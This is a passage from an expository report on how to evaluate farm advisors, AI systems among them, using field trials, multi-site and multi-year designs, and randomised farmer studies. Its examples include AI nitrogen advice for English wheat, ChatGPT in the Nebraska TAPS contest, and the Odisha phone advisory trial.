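The advisor's own skill may change as well. A model trained on the rains of 1979 to 2018 could do worse as conditions move away from those years, and hindcasts for 1965–1978 test it on an earlier climate rather than a later one. Good hindcasts still show that the model can handle years outside its training data. But when results from old and recent seasons differ, the recent ones deserve more weight, even though there are fewer of them.

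Hindcasts are also less useful for judging farm advice than for judging forecasts. An evaluator can use rain gauge records to score a forecast of when the rains began in 1972. But those records can't show whether a farmer should have waited to sow, because that depends on what a later sowing would have yielded, and almost nobody sowed a second strip two weeks later to compare the harvests.

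## Comparing recommendations in field trials over sites and years

In a field trial, researchers grow a crop under the recommended practice and the usual one side by side in the same season, which provides the counterfactual that most farms lack. One trial is rarely enough to judge an advisor, because the same advice can help in one field or year and do harm in another. Plant breeders face this problem with every new variety, and researchers can use their methods to work out how many plots, sites and years are enough.

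### Plots, blocks and replicates

Suppose the lower half of a sloping field yields 0.5 t/ha more than the upper half because of its soil. If a trial tested the advice in one large plot at the bottom and the usual practice in one at the top, the soil would make the advice look 0.5 t/ha better than it was. Researchers avoid this by dividing the field into blocks small enough for the soil to be fairly even and growing both treatments in each block. They randomly assign the treatments to plots within each block, so that unknown soil differences are equally likely to favour either treatment.

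Each repeat of a treatment is a replicate. Averaging over replicates reduces the noise, and the spread among them shows how much noise there is. If the yields of four plots given the same treatment differ by 1 t/ha, a gap of 0.3 t/ha between two treatments is little evidence that one is better.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grower-in-the-loop AI for Deployable Precision Fertilisation in Sustainable Agriculture*, tested an AI advisor this way on winter wheat in England. Their system predicts how yield will respond to nitrogen and recommends the most profitable rate. In 2024–25 they compared its recommendations with agronomists' programmes in five trials, with four or six plots per treatment. In 2025–26 they repeated the comparison in two commercially run trials, this time with recommendations that a language model had adjusted for problems such as waterlogged fields. Yield didn't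 differ significantly in any of the seven comparisons, and the AI recommended 21% less nitrogen on average.

The table shows three of these results. The intervals are approximations calculated from the published P-values. The last column uses the AHDB prices from the wheat example, where a kilogram of nitrogen costs as much as 5 kg of grain.

| Trial | Nitrogen saved by the AI | Yield difference (AI minus agronomist) | 95% interval | Yield loss that would cancel the saving |
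|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1, 2024–25 | 123 kg/ha | −0.36 t/ha | −1.2 to 0.5 | 0.62 t/ha |
| C1, 2025–26 | 70 kg/ha | +0.14 t/ha | −1.2 to 1.5 | 0.35 t/ha |
| C2, 2025–26 | 30 kg/ha | −0.18 t/ha | −1.1 to 0.7 | 0.15 t/ha |

All three intervals include losses well beyond the break-even point. At C2 in 2025–26, the best estimate is that the AI's advice lost slightly more in grain than it saved in fertiliser, although the difference was "not significant". Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the 2025–26 intervals were wide and that they didn't test for equivalence. In such a test, the evaluator sets the largest acceptable loss beforehand, say 0.15 t/ha, and passes the advice only if the data rule out a larger one.

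C1 and C2 also had plots at seven fixed nitrogen rates from 0 to 300 kg/ha. At C1 in 2024–25, yield levelled off above about 150 kg/ha. The AI recommended 197 kg/ha and the agronomists 320, both above that level. Always applying 180 kg/ha would probably have matched the agronomists' yield too, and saved more nitrogen than the AI did. A grower who already applied 200 kg/ha would have gained almost nothing from the system.

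At C1 the following year, every rate from 50 kg/ha upwards gave a yield within the trial's margin of error of the best one. A trial that can't distinguish 50 kg/ha from 300 is unlikely to distinguish 220 from 290. Extra plots like these cost money, but without them an evaluator can't tell whether two recommendations were equally good or the field was insensitive to the choice.

The evaluator also has to choose which outcome to compare. Wheat for milling typically needs 13% protein, and less nitrogen usually means less protein. In 2024–25 the AI's wheat had less protein than the agronomists' in all five trials, significantly so in four. In 2025–26 the system kept a late dose of nitrogen, and the difference was no longer significant in either trial. But at C1 the AI's wheat had 12.90% protein and the agronomists' 13.33%, so a buyer with a strict 13% limit would have marked down only the AI's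 crop. A trial for growers of milling wheat should therefore compare profit, including any premium for quality.

### ChatGPT in a farming competition

Testing Ag Performance Solutions (TAPS) is a yearly farm management competition run by the University of Nebraska–Lincoln. Each team manages a small "farm" of several plots scattered at random through one field. The teams make the decisions and university staff carry them out, so a team gains nothing from having better machinery or more careful workers. Teams submit their decisions through a website that records the time, so they can't revise a decision after the weather is known.

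In 2024 researchers at the university entered ChatGPT-4o in the irrigated maize contest at North Platte. They gave it soil reports, records of past TAPS decisions, and weather and soil moisture readings. It chose the seed, when to kill the cover crop, how much to irrigate, and when to apply fertiliser and pesticide through the irrigation system. Its plots ranked 8th of 31 in yield and 13th in agronomic efficiency, the extra grain per unit of nitrogen compared with an unfertilised control.

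An entrant ranked purely by chance would finish 8th or better 26% of the time (8 ÷ 31), so the result is weak evidence of skill. It does show that ChatGPT could get through a season without a serious blunder. However, *Can AI Improve Farm Decision-Making?* (2026), the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's summary of the experiment, reports that researchers occasionally adjusted the recommendations and that the AI did not decide how to sell the grain.

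UNL-TAPS's *Farm Management Competitions Report* gives results for 33 of the 38 farms in the 2024 contest without identifying the one the AI managed. Only Farm 20 among these fits both of the AI's ranks. The table compares it with the farm that won the prizes for yield and profit, and with Farm 36, which university staff managed as a benchmark outside the competition.

| | Farm 20 (probably the AI) | Farm 6 (winner) | Farm 36 (university benchmark) |
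|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 17.4 t/ha | 18.5 t/ha | 18.5 t/ha |
| Nitrogen applied | 235 kg/ha | 215 kg/ha | 196 kg/ha |
| Irrigation | 284 mm | 228 mm | 181 mm |
| Profit per acre | $10 | $178 | $125 |

How well Farm 20 did depends on the baseline. Its yield was 1.0 t/ha above the contest average of 16.4 t/ha, and the University of Nebraska–Lincoln describes the AI's yield as statistically higher than that of the average farmer-managed plots. But several teams irrigated very little, which pulled the average down. Farm 20 was only 0.6 t/ha above the median competitor, and 1.0 t/ha below the university's benchmark, which used less water and less nitrogen. A Nebraska farmer who could get the university's recommendations for free would have had no reason to switch to ChatGPT that year.

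About $17 of the $115 gap in profit between Farms 20 and 36 came from the grain price, which wasn't the AI's responsibility. Most of the rest came from the lower yield. Missing information may explain the heavy irrigation, since the university's summary lists irrigation costs and real-time weather forecasts among the information the AI sometimes lacked.

None of these comparisons is precise, because each farm had only three plots. If yields of identically managed plots in this field have a standard deviation of 1 t/ha, about 6% of the average, the mean of three plots has a standard error of 0.58 t/ha. Changing Farm 20's yield by up to that amount in either direction, with every other farm unchanged, could rank it anywhere from 4th to 16th.

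### The reported win at Mead

The trade site Farms.com reports in *AI Supports Smarter Crop Management* (2026) that an AI-assisted team led by Nipuna Chamara, one of the Nebraska researchers, took first place for maize yield in the 2025 contest at Mead. The university's *TAPS* page on IANR News carries the headline "Winning contest entry shows AI's agricultural potential". But Nebraska Extension's *Top Farm Management Strategies Recognized at Ninth Annual TAPS Awards* (2026) lists six other people as the team that won the yield prize for irrigated maize at Mead, and doesn't name Chamara among the winners of any of the 18 awards.

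Both accounts could be true. In 2024 the university's benchmark farm narrowly had the highest yield at North Platte, but the prize went to Farm 6 because the benchmark wasn't competing. Chamara works for the university, so the AI-assisted entry may have been outside the competition too. That is a guess, and anyone counting the result as a win would first need to confirm it from the individual farms' yields.

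Even a confirmed win would be weaker evidence of skill than it seems. According to UNL-TAPS's *2025 Sprinkler Irrigated Corn Farm Management Competition*, the rules provided for about 30 teams with four plots each. If all 30 had made equally good decisions, and plots varied as in the last example, luck alone would put the top team about 1 t/ha above the average. An AI team is also more likely to make the news when it wins.

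The two results together would be stronger evidence if they came from the same advisor, because an entrant with no skill would finish 8th or better out of 31 one year and 1st out of 30 the next only about 0.9% of the time. But the system changed between the two years. In 2024 people had to type in the data, while the 2025 system could look up weather and market information by itself. The field, the rivals and the list of decisions also changed.

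Both TAPS entries also tested a team of people and software. This matters because people can correct the software's mistakes. In the English wheat trials during the 2025–26 season, the language model applied the logic for feed wheat to a farm growing milling wheat, and an agronomist caught the error the same day. A farmer who uses a chatbot alone has no such protection. To measure what the software contributes, the researchers would need extra plots managed according to its original recommendations, mistakes included. They could limit the cost by adding these plots only where somebody had changed the advice.

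### Treating the advisor as a new variety

Before releasing a new variety, breeders grow it beside established varieties at several sites for several years, because success in one field isn't enough to justify release. This is called a multi-environment trial. An evaluator can test an advisor in the same way, by comparing the results of following the advice with those of the usual practice across sites and years.

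Let D be the yield with the advice minus the yield with the usual practice, measured on a pair of plots in the same block. Each measured difference is the sum of five parts:

D = long-run average effect + year effect + site effect + site-by-year effect + plot error

The evaluator wants to know the long-run average effect. The other four parts vary around zero, with variances σ²Y, σ²L, σ²LY and σ²e, known as the variance components. If the trial covers y years and l sites, with r pairs of plots per site each year, the uncertainty in the average difference is

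Var(mean D) = σ²Y/y + σ²L/l + σ²LY/(ly) + σ²e/(lyr)

and the standard error is the square root of this.

| Term | What it represents | Example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ²Y/y | Some years favour the advice at every site | Advice to sow late pays off across the region when the rains are late | More years |
| σ²L/l | Some sites favour the advice every year | Advice to cut nitrogen suits fields with rich soil | More sites |
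| σ²LY/(ly) | The advice does well or badly at one site in one year | A local storm washes out fertiliser applied on the recommended date | More sites or more years |
| σ²e/(lyr) | Neighbouring plots differ for reasons unrelated to the advice | Slugs, soil patches, errors in weighing the grain | More sites, years or replicates |

The year effect is divided only by the number of years because all the sites share it, much as neighbouring districts share a monsoon.

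Suppose the standard deviations are 0.2 t/ha for years, 0.2 for sites, 0.3 for site by year and 0.4 for plots. With one site, one year and four replicates, the variance is

0.04 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.16/4 = 0.21

so the standard error is √0.21 ≈ 0.46 t/ha. With ten sites, five years and two replicates, it is

0.04/5 + 0.04/10 + 0.09/50 + 0.16/100 = 0.0154

so the standard error falls to 0.12 t/ha. The next table compares other designs. Power here is the chance of detecting advice that really adds 0.5 t/ha, using a two-sided 5% test and assuming that the evaluator knows the variance components.

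| Sites | Years | Replicates | Pairs of plots | Standard error | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.46 t/ha | 19% |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.41 t/ha | 23% |
| 50 | 1 | 2 | 100 | 0.21 t/ha | 66% |
| 100 | 1 | 2 | 200 | 0.21 t/ha | 68% |
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 100 | 0.12 t/ha | 98% |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 100 | 0.10 t/ha | More than 99% |

Four of these designs use 100 pairs of plots, yet their standard errors range from 0.10 to 0.41 t/ha. Putting all the plots in one field is the worst choice. Spreading them over 50 sites helps a lot, but doubling that to 100 barely changes the result. No number of sites can bring the standard error of a one-year trial below 0.20 t/ha, the standard deviation of the year effect.

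Even the single site with four replicates is better than the before-and-after comparison on the maize farm, which had about an 8% chance of detecting the same half-tonne gain after eight years. Weather still adds uncertainty to a side-by-side trial, but only by changing how well the advice works.

Real plots can be noisier than those in the example. In the four comparisons at C1 and C2, the P-values imply that the difference between two plots had a standard deviation of roughly 0.7 to 1.3 t/ha. Raising the plot standard deviation in the example from 0.4 to 1 t/ha would increase the standard error at a single site from 0.46 to 0.65. The standard error of the ten-site, five-year trial would increase only from 0.12 to 0.15, because that trial averages over many more plots.

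### False precision in a one-year trial

A large one-year trial can look far more precise than it is. An analyst with 100 sites would normally calculate the standard error from the variation between sites. In the example this gives √((0.04 + 0.09 + 0.08)/100) ≈ 0.05 t/ha, while the true uncertainty about the long-run effect is 0.21 t/ha. The year effect is missing from the calculation because it moved all 100 results in the same direction.

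Even if the advice had no long-run effect, such a trial would show a statistically significant gain or loss about two times in three. The advice really would have helped or hurt in that year's weather, but the result would be wrong as a prediction for other years. A supplier could run the trial every year and publish only the good years, each with an honest-looking margin of error.

An evaluator can't estimate the size of the year effect from a trial that covers only one year. With two or three years the estimate is very rough, so the evaluator should either use a wider margin of error or use an estimate from similar trials. The power figures in the table are therefore too high.

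The number of years needed also depends on the size of the effect that matters. The 30 kg nitrogen cut breaks even at a yield loss of 0.15 t/ha. Suppose the cut has no effect on yield, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of ruling out a loss that large, with a 5% risk of wrongly passing a cut that causes it. The standard error then has to be no more than 0.15 ÷ 2.487 ≈ 0.06 t/ha. With the variance components from the example, this would take 11 years even with unlimited sites, and 17 years with 40 sites and two replicates.

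A small nitrogen cut probably has a steadier effect than that. If the effect's standard deviation is only 0.05 t/ha across years, 0.05 across sites and 0.1 for the site-by-year interaction, two years at 40 sites would be enough. An evaluator planning a trial therefore needs realistic estimates of these standard deviations for the kind of advice being tested. The effect of advice on when to sow probably varies more than the effect of advice on the last few kilograms of fertiliser.

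### What official variety trials have learned

Variety trials offer some guidance on how to divide up the plots. *Estimation of the Optimal Number of Replicates in Crop Variety Trials* (Yan, 2021) applied a formula of the same structure to Canadian oat trials from 2015 to 2019. Each year, the trials compared 36 oat lines at several sites in Ontario and elsewhere, with three or four replicates.

The next table gives the Ontario results. Interaction here means that the lines' relative yields changed from site to site. Heritability is the share of the variation in the lines' average yields that is due to consistent differences between the lines rather than to interaction or plot error.

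| Year | Sites | Interaction variance ÷ variance between lines | Plot error variance ÷ variance between lines | Heritability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 4 | 2.23 | 2.36 | 0.59 |
| 2016 | 5 | 1.83 | 2.25 | 0.68 |
| 2017 | 5 | 3.14 | 3.26 | 0.56 |
| 2018 | 5 | 0.87 | 2.25 | 0.78 |
| 2019 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.82 |

In three of the five years, the interaction with sites was much larger than the consistent differences between lines. In 2017, for example, heritability was

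1 ÷ (1 + 3.14/5 + 3.26/(5 × 4)) ≈ 0.56

Doubling the replicates from four to eight would have raised it only to 0.58, while doubling the sites from five to ten would have raised it to 0.72. Yan concludes that two replicates would have been enough, saving a third to a half of the plots, and that several of the trials needed more sites.

These figures come from single years, so they can't separate a line that is always better from one that suited that year's weather. Both count as differences between lines, so heritability for the following year will be lower than the table shows. That is a good reason to test for more than one year, and Yan notes that most committees that approve new varieties require two or three.

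In the worked example, ten sites with two replicates give a standard error of 0.18 t/ha after two years and 0.15 t/ha after three. Either is small enough to detect an advisor who adds 0.5 t/ha, but too large to rank advisors who differ by 0.1 t/ha.

Extra years of trials also improve predictions of the next year's results, but only up to a limit. Suppose the long-run effects of rival advisors have a standard deviation of 0.2 t/ha, and an evaluator tests them all at the same ten sites with two replicates. Under the assumptions of the example, one year's results have a correlation of 0.44 with the next year's. Averaging three years raises this to 0.55, and averaging five raises it to 0.59. Even an unlimited record would reach only 0.66, because next year's weather and plot errors remain unpredictable. A farmer should therefore expect the advisor with the best record to lose to a rival fairly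 often.

At Brandon, Manitoba, in 2018, plot errors were so large that the data showed almost no difference between lines. Including this site raised the estimated number of replicates needed that year from 2.4 to 9.5. Yan treats the trial as a failure and reports the results both with and without it. An evaluator testing an advisor should set the rule for excluding sites beforehand and base it on plot error alone. Otherwise, a supplier could find a reason to discard the sites where its advice did badly.

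Keeping an advisor unchanged for a five-year trial is probably harder than paying for the trial. The English wheat system went through three versions in three seasons. The earliest, in 2023–24, recommended 18% more nitrogen than standard practice without any gain in yield, whereas the later two recommended less. Yan puts the usual budget for one plot at 40–50 Canadian dollars. Ten sites with two replicates of two treatments need 40 plots a year, so the plots would cost 8,000–10,000 dollars over five years. Supervision and extra treatments would add to this, but the total would still be small for a service with hundreds of thousands of users.

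Unlike a variety, an advisor may recommend what the farmer would have done anyway. The evaluator doesn't need to grow plots in those cases, but should include them in the average as a difference of zero. If the advice adds 0.4 t/ha where it differs from usual practice, and it differs on half of the farms, the average gain is 0.2 t/ha. A supplier who left out the other farms would report twice that gain.

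The formula also assumes that the sites are a random sample of the farms that will use the advice. Research stations often have better soil and more careful management than nearby farms, and adding more stations doesn't correct this bias.

### When an average hides the bad years

An advisor whose recommendations do well on average can still be a poor choice for some farmers. In the 2019 oat trials that Yan describes, some lines resistant to crown rust, a fungal disease, yielded well at four sites in southern and eastern Ontario where the disease is common, but poorly at New Liskeard in the north, where it rarely occurs. An advisor who relied on the average over all five sites would recommend these lines to northern growers, who would get poor yields. Yan suggests dividing such a region into areas where the same varieties do well, and judging the varieties separately in each.

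The accuracy of nitrogen advice also varies from field to field. Wang and colleagues cite a study of six English wheat fields in which the national guidelines recommended 190–210 kg/ha for every field, while the most profitable rate ranged from 10 to 322 kg/ha. Advice that is about right on average can still be badly wrong for most of the farms that receive it.

Differences between years are harder to deal with, because a farmer can choose an advisor who suits the local soil but can't choose the weather. Suppose an advisor recommends a maize variety and fertiliser plan that do well in normal years and badly in dry ones, and one year in four is dry.

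| | Usual practice | With the advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 3.0 t/ha | 3.4 t/ha | +0.4 t/ha |
| Dry year | 1.0 t/ha | 0.5 t/ha | −0.5 t/ha |
| Long-run average | 2.5 t/ha | 2.68 t/ha | +0.18 t/ha |

The advice raises the average yield by 7%, so a farmer with savings should probably follow it. But a family that needs 0.8 t/ha to feed itself goes hungry in a dry year if it follows the advice, whereas the usual practice still yields enough. The gain in normal years may not be worth that risk.

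A short trial can miss this. If dry years occur independently, a three-year trial has a 42% chance of containing none, and a five-year trial has a 24% chance. In a trial with no dry year, the advice would appear to add 0.4 t/ha. Adding nearby sites wouldn't help much, because a drought usually affects them all. Adding sites in drier districts is better, because they show each year how the advice performs when water is short. Some researchers also put roofs over plots to keep off the rain. Neither method is quite the same as a drought on the farmer's own land, but both can reveal a serious weakness before a real drought occurs.

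Evaluators should therefore define a dry year before looking at the yields, and report the results for dry and wet years separately. A five-year trial will typically contain only one dry year, so the dry-year results are a reason to investigate further rather than a reliable estimate.

### Replaying old trials

A few long-running experiments make it possible to test nitrogen advice on dozens of past seasons, which ordinary farm records can't do. At Broadbalk, a wheat experiment run by Rothamsted Research in southern England, researchers have grown plots at five to seven nitrogen rates every season for decades. An evaluator can fit a curve through the yields, find the rate that would have been most profitable, and work out how much the advisor's rate would have lost:

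Loss = best possible profit − profit at the recommended rate

where profit is the yield minus the amount of grain that would pay for the nitrogen. A loss of zero means that the advisor chose the ideal rate.

Wang and colleagues predicted each of 53 Broadbalk seasons between 1968 and 2022 from the other 52. The median loss from the system's raw recommendations was only 0.13 t/ha per season, but in 2002 and 2022 the loss was between 2 and 3 t/ha. If the loss had been 0.13 t/ha in each of the other 51 seasons, those two would account for over 40% of the total.

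To make the recommendations safer, the researchers pulled each predicted curve towards the long-run average for that part of the field, a form of shrinkage, and then adjusted the recommended rate. This lowered the median loss from 0.080 to 0.061 t/ha, calculated over individual curves rather than whole seasons, but the improvement could easily be due to chance (P = 0.65). They then applied the same correction to 43 seasons from another Rothamsted experiment, at Woburn, which had not been used to develop it. The typical loss fell by a similar proportion, but only 24 of the 43 seasons improved, and in the drought of 1976 the loss rose from 0.26 to 0.47 t/ha.

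The researchers had tuned the correction to minimise the median loss. The median does not reflect how bad the worst seasons are, so it is a poor target for a farmer who fears them. The correction reduced losses in some of the most expensive seasons at Broadbalk, but 2002 and 2022 remained costly. An evaluator should ask for the average loss and the losses in the worst few seasons as well as the median.

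The test may also slightly overstate how well the system performs. Growers receive the recommendation at sowing, in autumn, but the predictions are based partly on weather from October to February, which nobody knows at that point.

Long-term experiments are rare, and an evaluator can use them only to test advice on choices that varied between their plots. Broadbalk can test advice on how much nitrogen to apply, but not on whether to sow a week later. Trials in which researchers manage the plots also cannot show whether farmers would follow the advice. Testing that requires a trial that randomises farmers instead of plots.

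## What randomised trials on farms can show

Advice can only help farmers who hear, believe and act on it, so testing an advisory service means studying farmers as well as crops. Comparing farmers who follow the advice with farmers who don't can be badly misleading, because the two groups would probably have had different harvests anyway.

### The trouble with comparing followers and non-followers

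Suppose 100 farmers grow rice in a village. Half of them weed on time and buy good seed, and they harvest 3.0 t/ha. The other half harvest 2.4 t/ha. An advisory service gives advice that has no effect on yield, and 40 of the careful farmers and 10 of the others follow it. The followers average (40 × 3.0 + 10 × 2.4) ÷ 50 = 2.88 t/ha and everyone else averages 2.52 t/ha, so the advice appears to raise yields by 14%.

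In general,

Followers' average − non-followers' average = effect of the advice on followers + the gap there would have been without it

The last term is selection bias. Surveying more farmers doesn't reduce it. It can also make good advice look bad, for instance if farmers mostly ask for help when their crop is already failing. Researchers can match each follower with a non-follower of similar age, education and landholding, but this only removes recorded differences, and few surveys record how carefully a farmer weeds.

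Randomisation solves the problem by assigning access to the advice by chance. If a coin toss gives 50 of the 100 farmers access, each group will contain about 25 careful farmers and average about 2.7 t/ha. Any imbalance is due to luck, and the standard error allows for it.

### Being offered advice and following it

Researchers can randomise which farmers are offered advice, but they can't force anyone to follow it. So they compare everyone who got the offer, including farmers who never answered the advisor's calls, with everyone who didn't get it. This comparison measures the effect of the offer, called the intention-to-treat effect. Dropping the farmers who didn't answer would reintroduce selection bias.

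The effect of following the advice is harder to estimate. If the offer affects only the farmers it persuades to follow the advice, then

Effect of following = effect of the offer ÷ (share following with the offer − share following without it)

Suppose offering farmers advice raises their average yield by 2%, and 40% of them follow the advice if they get the offer but nobody does otherwise. Those who followed it then gained 5% on average. Farmers who ignored the offer might have gained less by following the advice, so the 5% may not apply to them.

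A government deciding whether to fund a service needs to know the effect of offering it, while a farmer who intends to follow the advice cares more about the effect of following it. Low take-up also makes a trial expensive. If only 40% of farmers follow the advice, the average effect is 40% as large as it would be if everyone did, and detecting it takes about six times as many farmers (1 ÷ 0.4²).

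### The Odisha trial

One of the largest trials of this kind tested Ama Krushi, a free phone service for farmers in the Indian state of Odisha. The non-profit Precision Development (PxD) built it with the state government. Farmers get a recorded message each week and can phone in questions for agronomists to answer. The advice comes from human experts rather than a language model, but it reaches farmers in much the same way as advice from newer AI services.

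In *The impact of digital agricultural extension service*, Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) offered the service to a randomly chosen half of 13,675 rice farmers. The first 5,204 joined before the 2021 monsoon season and the other 8,471 before the 2022 season. Only the first group answered surveys after the harvests, and about 80% of them completed at least one. The dropouts who had been offered the service didn't differ noticeably from those who hadn't.

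The take-up rate depends on how take-up is defined. In 2021, 94% of farmers offered the service listened to at least one advisory call for more than ten seconds. But the average farmer picked up 55% of the calls and heard most of the message in 24% of them. That farmer spent 28 minutes on the service over the season.

| Outcome | Effect of the offer |
|---|---|
| Use of recommended practices, 2021 | 0.07–0.10 standard deviations higher |
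| Rice yield, both years | 1.7% higher |
| Total rice harvest, both years | 4.1% higher |
| Farmers losing some of their crop, 2022 | About 58% instead of 61% |
| Farmers losing more than half of their crop, 2022 | About 19% instead of 21% |
| Profit, 2021 | About 4% higher, but anywhere from a loss of 1,493 rupees to a gain of 2,146 |

The increase in the harvest is better established than the increase in yield. Some of the extra harvest may have come from planting more land. Among farmers who started with below-average yields, extra land could explain about 60% of the first year's gain. The profit result is weak evidence either way. Cole and colleagues had calculated beforehand that measuring profit precisely would require a survey about ten times as large.

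These results come from farmers' own reports, and a farmer who has heard several messages about zinc fertiliser may be more inclined to report using it. Cole and colleagues therefore also estimated yields from satellite images of every farmer's main rice plot. They trained a machine-learning model on 1,247 crop cuts, in which field workers harvest and weigh part of a field. Its estimates showed a gain in 2021 and none in 2022. The model's typical error was 1,194 kg/ha, over a third of the average yield, and its estimates were too close to the average, so they would tend to understate any gain.

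Cole and colleagues suggest that the 2022 satellite result was wrong because farmers had changed which parts of their plots they planted since the team mapped them in 2021. Farmers' harvest figures for those plots match the satellite result when divided by the mapped area, but not when divided by the area farmers said they had planted. This explanation is plausible, but it means the evidence for a higher yield in 2022 depends on farmers' estimates of how much land they planted.

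Farmers benefited mainly in areas with certain kinds of bad weather. Where heavy rain submerged fields in 2021, farmers with the offer harvested 9.4% more than farmers without it. Where rain was scarce in 2022, the offer cut the share of farmers who lost more than half their crop by 5.8 percentage points, or about a fifth. The offer made almost no difference where a river flooded in August 2022. Ama Krushi had no advance information about the flood, and there may have been little that farmers could do.

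Cole and colleagues made 36 such estimates for different outcomes and kinds of weather. The first two results remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of estimates, though the first only at the 10% level. But most of the excess rain in 2021 fell over two days in September, so the trial tested the advice against a single storm.

The trial may understate the effect of the advice. Most farmers in the area get their information from other farmers and seed dealers, so those who weren't offered the advice may have heard some of it from neighbours who were. But everyone in the trial owned a phone and had said they wanted such a service. PxD's *Customized digital advice can help farmers reduce crop loss* reports that the five districts covered several climate zones but weren't a random sample of the state. Three of the four researchers work for PxD or sit on its board,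 though they registered their analysis plan before the first follow-up survey.

### Personalised advice and generic advice

Developers of farm chatbots often promise advice tailored to each farmer. *Impacts of Personalized Picture-based Crop Advisories* (Ceballos, Chugh and Kramer, 2024) tested whether tailoring makes advice more useful. The trial covered about 3,200 farmers in 100 villages in the Indian state of Haryana and 157 in Kenya, over three seasons. In a random half of the villages, farmers could send smartphone pictures of their crops to agronomists, who usually replied within two days. Farmers in the other villages got generic messages.

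Personalised advice had no significant effect on farmers' knowledge, yields, crop damage or income. Farmers who got it used slightly less fertiliser and pesticide, but they didn't rate their messages as more relevant or personal than farmers with generic advice did. Personal advice might therefore still help if farmers recognise it as personal. The trial also can't show whether either kind of advice was better than none, because every village received some.

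Farmers who said they had received and read many messages did better than similar farmers who hadn't, whether the messages were personalised or generic. Ceballos and colleagues conclude that services should concentrate on getting farmers to engage with advice. That may be right, but this comparison wasn't randomised. Farmers chose whether to read the messages, and although the researchers matched the two groups on recorded characteristics, readers may have been more diligent farmers to begin with. The randomised comparison between personalised and generic advice is much stronger evidence.

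### The chatbot trials in Kenya and Nigeria

Researchers have registered at least two large trials of AI chatbots for farmers, and neither is due to finish before 2027. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) describes a trial in Kenya of Farmer.Chat, Digital Green's chatbot. *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* (Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo, 2026) describes a trial in northern Nigeria that tests whether a chatbot should tell maize farmers about risk.

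| | Kenya | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| Planned sample | 3,000 observations in 600 villages | 1,680 households in 240 villages |
| Group 1 | No intervention | Chatbot giving a single estimate of the return on fertiliser |
| Group 2 | Farmer.Chat | Chatbot that also explains how returns vary |
| Group 3 | A video meant to raise farmers' aspirations | As group 2, plus a short video about risk |
| Group 4 | Farmer.Chat and the video | As group 2, plus an investment game with real payoffs |
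| Main outcomes | Use of advice, knowledge, farming practices, control over decisions | Fertiliser spending, farm management, trust in the advice, yield, profit margin |
| Dates | September 2025 to March 2027 | May 2026 to December 2027 |

Both trials randomise whole villages, so that farmers are less likely to pass the advice on to the comparison group. Only the Kenyan trial compares having the chatbot with not having it. In the Nigerian trial every farmer gets a chatbot, so the results could show that risk information helps, but not that the chatbot does.

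The Kenyan trial could easily miss a typical effect on yield. Suppose the 3,000 observations are separate farmers, five in each village, and yields within a village have a correlation of 0.1. Suppose also that the standard deviation of yields is about 62% of the average, as it was in Odisha before the trial. Comparing all villages with Farmer.Chat to all those without it would then have 80% power only for a gain of about 7.5%. Adjusting for farmers' earlier yields would lower that figure somewhat, but Cole and colleagues cite a review of seven digital advice programmes that found an average gain of only 4%. Abate lists productivity as a secondary outcome, which seems sensible. Finding no significant effect on yield would be weak evidence against the chatbot.

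### Thousands of farmers, one season of weather

The Odisha surveys covered 5,204 farmers but only two seasons, so they provide a lot of evidence about how farmers differ but little about the effects of weather. Adding farmers would not reduce the uncertainty caused by differences between years, just as adding sites to a crop trial would not.

In *External Validity in a Stochastic World*, Rosenzweig and Udry (2019) estimated, year by year, the extra profit that farmers earned from each extra unit of money spent on ploughing, seed and fertiliser at planting. In Ghana, a randomised trial had given some farmers cash grants or rainfall insurance, which led them to invest more. In one group of Ghanaian villages, the estimated return was 54% in the first year, −192% in the second and 248% in the third. Across all the villages and years, a little over half of the variance in the estimates was sampling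 noise. After shrinkage to allow for this noise, the three estimates were still 32%, −112% and 146%.

Rosenzweig and Udry then used the effect of rainfall on returns, together with long rainfall records, to work out how often a study of one random season would come close to the long-run average return.

| Distance from the long-run average return | India | Ghana |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 percentage points | 1.2% of seasons | 2% |
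| Within 30 percentage points | 4% | 4% |
| Within 50 percentage points | 6% | 6% |

These chances assume an unlimited number of farmers and count only variation caused by rainfall, so the true chances are even lower. Crop prices alone could make the return 50–70% higher in the best year than in the worst. The test is stricter for India, though, because an error of 50 percentage points matters much less there. The estimated return in a season of average rainfall was over 600% in India, compared with about 100% in Ghana.

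Repeating the study would improve the estimate only slowly. If returns are normally distributed, a 6% chance of landing within 50 points implies a standard deviation of about 660 points. Averaging ten seasons would raise the chance to about 19%, and reaching 80% would take nearly 300 seasons.

The effect of advice probably varies much less than this, because advice usually changes only part of what a farmer does. Suppose a service raises yields by 2% on average, the true effect varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and yields vary between farmers by 60% of their average. The table shows how often a trial that enrolled new farmers each season would wrongly show that the service reduced yields.

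| Farmers in each group, per season | Seasons | Standard error | Chance of a negative estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 1 | 3.4 points | 28% |
| 25,000 | 1 | 3.0 points | 26% |
| 500 | 5 | 2.2 points | 18% |
| 2,500 | 5 | 1.5 points | 10% |

Spreading the same 2,500 farmers over five seasons does far more good than recruiting ten times as many for one season.

Trials that run for several years should enrol some new farmers each season. In Odisha, 94% of the first group listened to any advice in 2021 and 84% did in 2022. Among the farmers who joined in 2022, 93% listened. A smaller effect on the first group in the second year could therefore be due to fading interest or to different weather. Surveying both groups in 2022 would have helped separate these explanations, because both had the same weather.

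A cheaper approach is to compare villages with different rainfall in the same year instead of repeating a trial over several years. In Ghana, Rosenzweig and Udry used how returns varied with rainfall across villages in one year to predict returns in a later year. The predictions had correlations of −0.20, 0.38 and 0.44 with the actual returns. One reason for the erratic results is that wetter villages also tend to be richer, and richer farmers may invest differently. Following the same farmers over two years avoids that bias, but predictions made this way had a correlation of only 0.39 with returns in the third year. With just 11 groups of villages, none of these correlations is clearly different from zero.

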